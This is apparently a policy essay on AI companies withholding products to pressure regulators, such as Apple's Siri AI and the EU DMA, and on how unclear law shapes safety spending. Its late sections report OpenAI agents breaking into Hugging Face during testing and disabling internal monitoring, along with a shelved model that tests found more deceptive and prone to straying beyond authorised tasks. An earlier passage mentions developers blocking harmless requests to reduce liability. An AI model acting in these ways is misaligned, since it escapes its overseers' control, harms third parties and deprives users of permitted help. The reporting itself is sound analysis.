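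Withholding a product can work only if the regulator is able to give way. An official who applies a statute often has no power to suspend it, and a legislature may take years to amend it. Officials usually have some say over deadlines, acceptable safeguards and whom to investigate first, so a company may win a concession short of an exemption. But a regulator that gives way to one company invites others to try the same thing.

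Finally, the company must be able to bear the lost sales for long enough. To see how demanding this is, suppose that launching under the rule would earn a company 100 a quarter and that an exemption would add 30. The figures are invented and ignore discounting. The company withholds the product for two quarters, which costs it 200, and then launches whatever the regulator has decided. If it wins the exemption, it gains an extra 30 a quarter for eight quarters, or 240. Write p for the probability that withholding wins an exemption the company would not otherwise have got. The move pays only if:

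240p > 200, so p > 83%

The company needs such good odds because it gives up all the profit from the product to gain a fraction more later. Even if it were certain to succeed, it should not withhold the product for longer than 2.4 quarters.

Precedent can lower the chance of success the company needs. Suppose that other countries will copy the rule if the company accepts it in the EU, that the copied rules would cost the company 160 over the same eight quarters, and that an EU exemption would prevent the copying. Success is then worth 400, and the company needs only a 50% chance of it. If seeing a product withheld made other governments more cautious, the company would gain something even if it failed to win the exemption.

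| Variation | Cost of withholding | Gain | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 200 | 240 after success | 83% |
| An exemption also saves 160 in other countries | 200 | 400 after success | 50% |
| Failure also saves 40 in other countries | 200 | 400 after success, 40 after failure | 44% |
| Basic example, but withholding costs only 20 a quarter | 40 | 240 after success | 17% |

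Failure could also hurt the company abroad. If it convinced other governments that the company always complies in the end, and this cost the company 40, the chance of success needed would rise from 44% to 55%.

The last row may fit a phone maker better than a company that sells AI subscriptions. A phone maker that withholds an assistant still sells the phone, so it loses only the customers who buy another brand or keep their old phone longer.

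After two quarters without an answer, the company has lost 200 and must decide whether to keep withholding the product. Another quarter costs 100, so it should continue if the chance of winning the exemption in that quarter is above 42%, assuming the exemption would still last eight quarters. The regulator can make the same calculation, and if it knows that the company is losing 100 a quarter, it has a reason to hold out.

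If a company threatens to withhold a product and regulators give in before the launch date, the company loses almost nothing and never has to withhold the product. A list of withheld launches omits these cases, so it will make the tactic look less successful than it is.

### What Apple would have to share

The European Commission has designated Apple as a gatekeeper under the DMA for the App Store, the Safari browser and the iPhone and iPad operating systems. Under the interoperability duty in Article 6(7), if one of Apple's own services uses a feature of the iPhone's operating system, Apple must give competing services equally effective access to that feature, free of charge. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, users must consent to the access, and Apple may protect the integrity of the system with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified.

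This demand is much larger for an assistant than for a pair of headphones. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) explains the measures that the Commission proposed for Google's Android in April 2026. Users could start a competing assistant in the same ways as Google's Gemini, for instance with a long press of the home button or a spoken phrase. That assistant could see what is on the screen and read data that Google's apps share with Gemini. It could also act inside other apps, for example by drafting a reply or making a booking, and use the AI models built into the phone.

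The Commission has not published equivalent measures for assistants on the iPhone. Scott Morton argues that the duty still applies to Siri because Siri would use features of a designated operating system. Apple's new models are based on Google's Gemini models, but she argues that the duty applies regardless because Apple still decides how the parts fit together.

Apple's Macs fall outside the duty because the Commission has not designated their operating system, so EU customers can use Siri AI on a Mac. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to phones. If either law were the main cause of the delay, Apple would presumably have withheld Siri AI from Macs too.

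### Apple Intelligence, 2024 to 2025

Apple had withheld AI features from the EU once before. In June 2024 it said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its first set of generative AI features, on EU iPhones that year. It also held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, and improved screen sharing. Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties" caused by the DMA.

American iPhone users got the first features in October 2024, and EU users got them about five months later, on 31 March 2025. Apple had won no visible concession by then. The DMA had not changed, and 12 days before the EU launch the Commission had ordered Apple to open nine other iPhone features to competing watches, headphones and similar devices. If Apple was bargaining in 2024, it seems to have given up or settled for something that neither side has disclosed.

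Ordinary preparation explains part of the delay. The March 2025 update also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so most Europeans could not have used the features in their own language much earlier. But preparation does not explain why iPhone owners in Ireland had to wait for an English version that users in Britain already had.

Apple also had less to share with competitors than it had expected, because earlier in March 2025 it had postponed worldwide the version of Siri that would draw on personal data and act inside other apps. Europeans mostly received tools for writing, summarising and editing pictures, so the launch left the hardest question about interoperability unanswered, and Apple had to face it when the new Siri was ready. The launch also left out iPhone Mirroring, which exposes the whole phone to another device.

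### Siri AI in 2026

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI and said that EU iPhones and iPads would not get it with that year's new software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* gives security as the reason. Apple said the regulators' interpretation of the DMA, which it called extreme, would let any company's assistant read and send messages, make purchases and open files as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. It pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

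Apple responded by proposing the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between competing assistants and the phone. The company offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a different account, saying that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said that the DMA did not prohibit the launch, and that the Commission could no more exempt Apple than a police officer could exempt a driver from the speed limit. The Commission adds in its Q&A that an exemption would have been illegal and might have strengthened Apple's position in a new market.

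The two accounts can describe the same plan. Apple would eventually have built access for competitors, but for up to 18 months Siri could have done things on an iPhone that other assistants could not. An assistant that has learned a user's habits over a year is hard to replace, so equal access that arrives that late may be worth little to a competitor. The head start could be worth a great deal to Apple. Google already pays Apple more than $20 billion a year in search revenue, according to Scott Morton, and control over which assistant iPhone owners use might one day be similarly valuable.

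Scott Morton finds Apple's security argument weak. She says that people who install an assistant want it to read their email and answer their messages, and that Apple could set standards for the companies that ask for access. This is a good reply to the claim that Apple cannot open the iPhone at all, but a weaker reply to the risk of hijacking, because a user's consent does not stop an attacker or cover the people who write to that user. Siri AI could be hijacked too, however, so the risk justifies careful checks on every assistant. It would justify a head start for Siri only if the checks on competitors took 18 months to build, which outsiders cannot easily verify.

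Both sides have since become more polite. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a video call on 30 June between Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. In October Apple added a sentence to its marketing material saying that it was working constructively with the EU (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) passed on a remark from an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than that sentence suggested, and guessed that Siri AI would reach the EU in spring 2027.

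On 8 December Siri AI was still missing from EU iPhones and iPads. John Ternus, who succeeded Cook in September, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to offer it to everyone, but in a way that preserved privacy and security, according to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026). Apple was still proposing to let other companies' models carry out users' requests as long as they kept none of the data. Although Apple says that it does not see Siri users' data either, this condition would probably hurt competitors more, since many of them keep past conversations on their own servers to make their assistants more useful.

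### Whether Apple is bargaining

Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who follows Apple closely, suspects that the company is counting on unhappy customers to pressure the Commission. In early October, he thought the delay would last about five months at best. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (Van Genabith, 2026) reports his view and stresses that Apple has not confirmed it.

The way Apple announced the delay supports Gurman's view. Companies usually mention missing regions in a footnote, whereas Apple named the law in a headline and criticised the regulators at length. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the unusually sharp statement more remarkable than the delay. But a company that sincerely believed the rule was dangerous might write the same statement, and would want customers to know whom to blame.

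HomeView, a new $299 Apple smart display that depends on Siri AI, is a more puzzling case. Apple began selling it in mid-November in the UK, the US and five other countries, but not in the EU or Japan, according to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026). AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) noted that this was the first time the dispute had kept Apple hardware out of the EU. At launch, HomeView's Siri worked only in English, which could explain its absence from Germany and Japan, but not from Ireland. The display's software is also not on the Commission's list of designated systems. HomeView may need an iPhone with Siri AI, as the Apple Watch does. If it does not, Apple could probably sell it in the EU now, and withholding it would look more like pressure.

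The tactic, if it is one, does not seem to be working. Many Europeans may not miss Siri AI much yet, because the test version still lacked several languages in November. mobiFlip suspects that Apple had not finished the product and found it convenient to blame the EU. Not everyone who does miss it blames Brussels. German sites for Apple enthusiasts, whose readers should be the most disappointed, accused Apple of blackmail in their headlines. A few websites are weaker evidence than a survey, but they suggest that Apple has not won the argument even among its fans.

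The Commission has shown no sign of granting an exemption, and the DMA gives it little room to do so. The Commission can suspend a duty when compliance would threaten a gatekeeper's economic viability in the EU, or exempt a company on grounds of public health or public security. Neither provision fits the launch of a new assistant. The Commission has more freedom over technical details and deadlines, which is probably what the two sides are discussing.

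Apple can bear the delay, at least for now. It does not need Siri AI to sell iPhones, so its position is closer to the last row of the table than to the first. Precedent also matters more to Apple than to most companies. Scott Morton names Australia, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as countries that might follow the EU on this issue. She also expects Apple to lose European customers if Android phones offer a choice of capable assistants. Those losses will grow if Google opens Android on schedule in 2027, so a longer delay may strengthen the Commission's position.

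### Uncertainty or a dispute over a known rule

Apple cited uncertainty in 2024, but in 2026 it mainly objects to a strict rule that it considers wrong. It already knows that the Commission applies Article 6(7) to assistants and expects competitors to have equivalent access from the first day, so it will not learn much more by waiting.

Some uncertainty remains over the law's security exception, which lets Apple protect the iPhone with strictly necessary and proportionate measures. Reasonable engineers could disagree about which measures qualify. Apple may also hope that EU courts will one day read the duty more narrowly than the Commission does.

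The DMA offers a way to reduce this kind of doubt. In specification proceedings, the Commission consults a gatekeeper and its competitors, then sets out exactly what the gatekeeper must do. The proceedings take six months and cannot end in a fine. Article 8 also lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to assess its planned measures, although the Commission may decline. If Apple's main problem were not knowing how to comply, it should prefer six months of proceedings to an open-ended delay. It might still avoid them because their result is binding and could require more than Apple hopes to concede in private talks.

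Google's treatment gives Apple some grounds for complaint. Gemini was already on European Android phones when the Commission opened specification proceedings against Google in January 2026. The draft measures gave Google until January 2027 to open most features and until July 2027 to open one of them, and did not require it to withdraw Gemini in the meantime. Google would have offered its assistant for well over a year before its competitors got equal access, which is roughly what Apple requested and the Commission called illegal. The cases differ legally because specification proceedings do not decide whether Google has been complying, and the Commission could still investigate it. But a developer might conclude, as from Meta's training plan, that it is better to launch first and negotiate afterwards.

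Civil society groups have mostly supported the Commission on interoperability. The Free Software Foundation Europe, for example, has intervened on its side in a court case about Apple's duties under the DMA. These groups argue that a company that controls the phone should not also decide which software can compete on it. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, found that the Commission's explanation differed considerably from the one Apple had repeated all summer.

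### News services in Spain, Australia and Canada

The Siri AI case is unresolved. Disputes over payment for news have gone on longer, and their outcomes are better known. In each dispute, a platform withdrew a service because it objected to a law it understood.

Spain passed a law in 2014 that made news aggregators pay publishers for showing extracts of their articles, and publishers could not waive the fee. Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect. The publishers' association that had lobbied for the fee soon asked the government to keep the service open. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil later estimated that the closure reduced daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%, with larger losses for smaller sites.

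Spain changed the law in November 2021, almost seven years after Google News closed there, when it had to put an EU copyright directive into national law. Publishers could then negotiate with Google individually or not charge at all, and Google News returned in June 2022. Google eventually got terms it could accept, but the closure was at most one of several causes. A company that hoped to win a concession would not plan to wait seven and a half years for it. Closing Google News cost Google little because the service carried no advertising, and Google may have preferred leaving to paying.

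In Australia the same tactic worked within days. Facebook blocked news there in February 2021, while parliament was considering a bill that would make platforms pay publishers. The government agreed to an amendment requiring it to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to that platform, and Facebook restored news about a week after the block began. The block removed something that millions of people used every day, and it came while ministers could still change the bill.

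Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta began to remove news from Facebook and Instagram there on 1 August. Wildfires forced tens of thousands of Canadians from their homes that month, and politicians blamed Meta rather than the law for keeping local news from evacuees. The federal government had already stopped advertising on both platforms. But Canadians' use of Facebook barely changed, according to outside estimates, so the block did Meta little harm. Two years later, the law was still in force and Meta was still blocking news.

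Google won larger concessions on the Canadian law by threatening to remove Canadian news from its search engine when the law took effect in December 2023. In November, the government agreed to let Google pay C$100 million a year into a single fund, less than the C$172 million that officials had earlier estimated it would owe. The threat was frightening because Canadian publishers depended heavily on Google's search traffic, and Google never had to carry it out.

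These cases suggest that pressure works best when people already rely on the service and officials can still change the rule. Siri AI meets neither condition well, because Europeans have never had it on their phones and the DMA has applied to Apple since 2024. The news laws also required payment, and the two sides could compromise on the amount, whereas Article 6(7) requires equal access for competitors. The Commission can negotiate over how and how quickly Apple provides that access, but it cannot easily accept partial access.

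### Withheld launches and the Digital Omnibus

Companies might also withhold products to influence lawmakers instead of the regulator. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, after two years in which Meta and Apple had kept AI products out of the EU and blamed its laws. If withholding those products had influenced the Commission, its proposals should have relaxed the rules that the companies complained about.

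The proposals only partly match the complaints. Apple's complaint was about the DMA, which the Omnibus did not amend. The Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk uses, but no well-known withheld launch involved those uses, and the unfinished technical standards were sufficient reason for the delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause without withholding any products.

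The proposed change to the GDPR is a better match because it would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, the question behind Meta's paused training plan and probably behind its exclusion of EU companies from some Llama models. Meta tried to use the delays to apply political pressure. In September 2024 it organised an open letter warning that inconsistent regulation would deprive Europe of the benefits of open models that can handle images and speech. Ericsson, SAP and Spotify were among the companies that signed it.

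Even here, other causes could have been enough to prompt the Omnibus proposal. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, criticised the GDPR and the AI Act in the same month as Meta's letter. It compared investment and growth in Europe and the US, and its argument did not depend on chatbots being unavailable in Europe. The proposal would also partly write into law what the European Data Protection Board had already accepted. The US government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules, though the Commission says it refused throughout the trade talks to change them or pause their enforcement. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a simplification for all businesses.

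Critics of the Omnibus see corporate influence, but mostly through ordinary lobbying. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions called on the Commission to halt the plan, arguing that it would weaken fundamental rights. A month earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying, estimated that digital companies and their associations were spending €151 million a year to influence the EU institutions. Companies that spend this much on meetings and position papers can press their case without keeping a product off the market.

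Withheld launches therefore probably helped the Omnibus a little by giving its supporters examples that voters could understand, but they are unlikely to have caused it. The AI Act's delay would very likely have happened without them, and the DMA, which Apple has attacked most openly, has so far kept its interoperability duty.

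## Whether unclear rules raise or lower spending on safety

Unclear law can also change how much developers spend on testing, safeguards, monitoring and security for the products they do release. A company that is unsure what the law requires might take extra precautions, or it might decide that compliance is not worth the effort. Research from the 1980s on accident law shows that either response can make business sense.

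### Too much care or too little

Many laws require "reasonable" care and leave a court to decide, after an accident, how much would have been enough. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), Calfee and Craswell studied a company choosing how much care to take before it knows what standard the court will set. They assume the company maximises its average profit and is indifferent to risk. Their 1984 article for lawyers, *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, covers the same problem.

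In an invented example, a company can take no extra care, moderate care or high care, and it pays for all the harm if a court finds it liable. Demanding courts excuse a company only if it took a great deal of care, while erratic courts find fault almost at random.

| | No extra care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Expected harm to others | 20 | 10 | 6 |
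| Total cost to society | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Chance of liability, demanding courts | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Company's expected cost, demanding courts | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Chance of liability, erratic courts | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Company's expected cost, erratic courts | 6 | 6.5 | 11.2 |

Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total cost. But the company chooses high care under demanding courts. It spends 6 more than on moderate care and prevents only 4 of harm, but it avoids a 70% chance of paying for an accident. It takes no extra care under erratic courts, because moderate care would cost 4 and save it only 3.5 in expected damages.

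The erratic courts also enforce the law less, since a careless company escapes liability 70% of the time. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because a company's choice also depends on how much extra care lowers its chance of liability. Suppose a careless company still has only a 30% chance of liability, but moderate care reduces that chance to 10% and high care reduces it to zero. The company's expected costs are then 6 if it is careless, 5 with moderate care and 10 with high care. It therefore chooses moderate care, even though these courts are more lenient than the erratic ones towards any company that takes care.

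Calfee and Craswell derived a general condition. Write x for the amount of risk the company takes, L(x) for the expected harm and F(x) for the chance that a court finds x too high. At the level of risk that is best for society, x*, taking slightly more risk changes the company's expected profit at this rate:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

L′ is how fast the harm grows with risk, and F′ is how fast the chance of liability grows. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm the company expects not to pay for. The part after it is the cost of being more likely to pay for all the harm, including harm that even a careful company would have caused. If the total is positive, the company takes too little care, and if it is negative, too much.

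Calfee and Craswell show that a company may take too much care even when courts are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. They found that companies are most likely to take too little care where the best policy is to reduce the chance of an accident almost to zero, because the expected harm at that point is small. Catastrophic AI accidents may be like this, if developers can make them that unlikely at a reasonable cost. A company that dislikes risk will take more care than their model predicts, but one that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe may take less, because it can lose no more than it owns.

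The usual remedy for weak enforcement is a larger penalty. In the example, doubling damages under the erratic courts would lead the company to choose moderate care. Under the demanding courts, halving damages would have the same effect, so a legislator who raised penalties just because the law was unclear could make excessive care worse. A fixed fine for every violation would work less well under the erratic courts. Each increase in care lowers the chance of liability by only five percentage points, so the fine would have to exceed 80, four times the harm expected from a careless company, before moderate care became worthwhile.

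An overly careful AI developer might also take measures that do little for safety, such as blocking harmless requests, removing a useful feature or writing long documents to show a court. These measures make sense for the company if they lower its chance of liability more cheaply than better testing does.

Companies usually dislike legal uncertainty, whether it raises or lowers their spending on safety. According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, uncertainty makes companies worse off when larger violations bring a higher chance of enforcement or a larger sanction. This helps explain why big corporations sometimes accept less favourable rules in return for clear ones. Uncertainty can benefit a company that acts only after a cautious regulator has approved its plans. A developer's call for clearer law is therefore not evidence that clearer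 law would lead it to spend more on safety.

### Safety spending that can wait

The company in Calfee and Craswell's model has to choose its level of care immediately, but an AI developer can often wait to see what a law will require. Coal plant owners waited in this way when they postponed expensive pollution controls during a lawsuit. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how closely the spending is tied to one rule.

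Suppose a legislature has an even chance of adopting a rule a year from now. A reporting system designed for that rule costs a developer 10 and saves it 24 if the rule passes, but nothing if it fails. Better monitoring of the developer's models also costs 10, and saves 12 in accidents and penalties whether or not the rule passes, including 1 during the coming year. Ignoring discounting, buying either one now is worth 2 on average. Waiting a year raises the value of the reporting system to 7, because the developer avoids wasting 10 if the rule fails, but lowers the value of the monitoring to 1, because the developer loses the first year's savings. The developer should therefore buy the monitoring now and postpone the reporting system.

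Uncertainty about future rules therefore favours safety measures that would be useful under any of them. Protection against model theft is a good candidate, because CSIS found security requirements in every law, bill and voluntary scheme it compared except a proposal by Anthropic. Outside evaluation is a riskier investment because the rules on it differ. Illinois requires it, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only require developers to disclose whether they used it. A developer that expects Congress to replace the state laws has a reason to avoid long contracts with auditors, even if auditors would find problems that its own staff miss.

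### Lawsuits over medical implants

Fear of liability may lead a company to leave a market instead of taking more care, as suppliers of materials for medical implants did in the 1990s. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 after many of its implants had broken up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the process took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, according to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

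DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same after similar lawsuits over breast implants. In a survey at the time, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Calfee and Craswell's result helps explain why these companies left the market. DuPont had already told its customers that they were responsible for judging whether its materials were suitable, and had often sent them research on adverse reactions. More such precautions would hardly have lowered its chance of being sued, whereas leaving the market nearly eliminated that risk.

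The withdrawals harmed companies that had nothing to do with jaw or breast implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for other kinds of implants with patents for medical devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, the implant patents fell by 36% relative to the comparison group. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers did not patent less, because implants brought them little revenue. The published version, Galasso and Luo (2022), reports the same pattern.

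Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Patenting did not rise above its normal level, although it should have if inventors had only postponed their projects, so the suppliers' withdrawal seems to have ended those projects permanently. But the 36% fall does not measure the effect of uncertainty alone, because the lawsuits raised the suppliers' expected costs as well as making them harder to predict.

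Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. Like DuPont, a developer of general-purpose models supplies many industries and may earn little from any one of them. If start-ups that sell medical chatbots go bankrupt after an accident, injured patients may sue the developer of the underlying model. The developer could respond by banning medical uses in its terms of service. This might prevent some accidents, but it would not make the model safer, and patients would lose any benefit from the chatbots.

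Lawsuits against the makers of finished devices had a more encouraging result. Galasso and Luo (2024; journal version 2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during or after litigation were less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and the companies filed more patents related to safety.

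Some of the delay in new devices may have harmed safety. If a company changes a design during a lawsuit, the people suing it may argue that the change proves the old design was defective, so lawyers advise caution. An AI developer that has caused an accident could hesitate to add a safeguard for the same reason. But it can usually update a model within days, and leaving a known fault unfixed for years would be hard to defend.

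Galasso and Luo summarise two earlier studies that suggest liability, on balance, encourages research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large US companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. Galasso and Luo's 2017 study found that inventors patented fewer medical devices in states that had reduced doctors' liability. Liability seems to do the most damage when it falls on a supplier that earns little from the risky use and can easily abandon it. None of these studies directly measures what companies spent on safety, and research spending also pays for products that are no safer than the old ones.

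### Surveys of companies facing AI rules

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) asked more than 1,000 US managers what they would do. They randomly chose some managers to read about AI regulation and compared their answers with those of a control group. Of those who read about regulation, some saw a proposed federal law covering AI in general, and others saw rules from their industry's regulator, a new California privacy law, or existing laws that already applied to AI.

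Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. They also planned to spend 3 percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, mostly by spending less on training staff and buying AI products. All four kinds of information made managers attach more importance to safety, but not all the results were statistically significant, according to the researchers' later Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* An important limitation, also raised in the summary, is that the experiment measured intentions, not behaviour.

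The experiment gives only indirect evidence on safety spending. Its budget had six categories, including research, hiring and computing, but none for safety. Money for strategy might pay for a risk assessment or for consulting unrelated to safety. The researchers also did not give some managers a clear rule and others an unclear version of it. Even a reminder of existing law increased planned spending on strategy, which suggests that managers were reacting partly to the mention of law itself.

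Industry surveys report larger effects, but companies with an interest in the results have paid for these surveys. The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology companies. Among AI developers, 58% in the EU and UK and 44% in the US said regulation had delayed launches. More than a third of the European developers said they had removed or weakened features to comply. Apple provided more than half of the association's sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. The association replied that its members decide its policies.

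Some of the lost features, which the association presents as a drawback of regulation, may have been unsafe. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, says developers removed features largely because of data handling and safety checks. If a check reveals that an app leaks medical records, removing the feature is the intended effect of the law. The survey does not show how often this happened, or how often developers removed a harmless feature because they could not tell whether it was legal.

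A survey for Amazon comes closer to measuring uncertainty. It found that 68% of European businesses struggled to understand their duties under the AI Act. According to Amazon, those businesses planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than businesses that understood the rules. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds* reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, commissioned the research with the consultancy Strand Partners. AWS sells AI services to these businesses and wants simpler rules. The comparison is also weak evidence that confusion reduces investment, because a company that plans to invest heavily in AI has more reason to study the law. The 28% covers all AI investment, so a company could spend less on AI while spending more on making it safe.

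### The code of practice and developers' own frameworks

The surveys are weak evidence about frontier developers, which are few and have large legal departments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was meant to give them more certainty about the AI Act, whose duties for the most powerful models are broadly worded. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code itself created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

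Under the safety chapter, signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model before selling it in the EU. They also arrange outside evaluations, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, if a company knows that following the code will greatly lower its chance of a fine, it has a strong reason to follow the code but less reason to exceed it.

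It is hard to name a safety measure that a signatory adopted because of the code. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 and Google did in 2024, before the code existed. The best candidate may come from Google DeepMind, which added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework in September 2025, two months after the code listed it among those that signatories must assess. But Google said the addition built on its own research, and it may have planned it anyway. Signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office and not to the public, so outsiders cannot check whether testing became more thorough.

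The laws also resemble what companies were already doing. CSIS found that US states enacted the modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. A developer's framework may therefore match the law because legislators copied the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests that such laws may change little. It finds that a minimum safety standard for finished products leaves investment unchanged if it is low enough, and only a higher one increases it.

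SB 53 may still matter, because it makes a large developer's published framework binding. Anthropic responded by publishing a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and keeping its older safety policy as a voluntary document. This lets the company promise more in the voluntary policy without necessarily making every promise enforceable under SB 53. Other developers could reduce their legal risk more simply by promising less or using vaguer words.

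An early dispute showed that a developer can write an unclear rule for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A company can remove such ambiguity by rewriting its framework, but in doing so it can choose the less demanding reading.

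New York went from a vague standard to a clearer and weaker one. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Nobody knew how a court would interpret that phrase, so developers could have taken too much care or too little. Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The Act does not apply until January 2027, so any effect on spending so far would come from developers preparing for it.

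Some developers promise safety measures that no current law clearly requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators desks, laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff, and to letting them publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei described had been EU law since August 2025 and that Amodei did not mention Europe. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it does not require permanent outside evaluators inside the company. Amodei said he was worried about groups of AI agents working together, as OpenAI's had done that summer. He may also have hoped to shape future law, since he wanted Washington to let competitors coordinate on safety.

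### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

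Both laws are much older than frontier AI and much vaguer than SB 53, so even a developer that follows every specific AI rule cannot be sure what a judge will call unfair. The break-in also happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models, so a developer cannot avoid such liability by withholding a launch. Other states are using general laws too. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, citing product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A coalition of attorneys general has also demanded more openness about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

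The possible penalty is very uncertain. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of its misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

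Whether California's suit against OpenAI leads other developers to spend more on safety depends on what the court blames the company for. Bonta says OpenAI ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately. If he wins on that basis, other developers will reduce their own risk of liability by monitoring their experiments better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. If developers believe that states sue whichever company has the most publicised accident, they will have less reason to spend on preventing smaller ones.

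The suit gives developers conflicting incentives about disclosure. Xinhua reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. This allegation gives developers a reason to disclose more. But Bonta also used the company's publications against it, including its report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer should not look for such problems, or at least not write about them.

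OpenAI appears to have begun improving its safeguards before California's investigation, which Bonta announced in September. It published a report on the breach on 26 August and has described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It had good reasons to make these changes even without the threat of a lawsuit, because the agents had compromised some of its own research systems. It may also have expected legal trouble from the day it discovered the breach.

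### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing figures

OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because of internal tests rather than law. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

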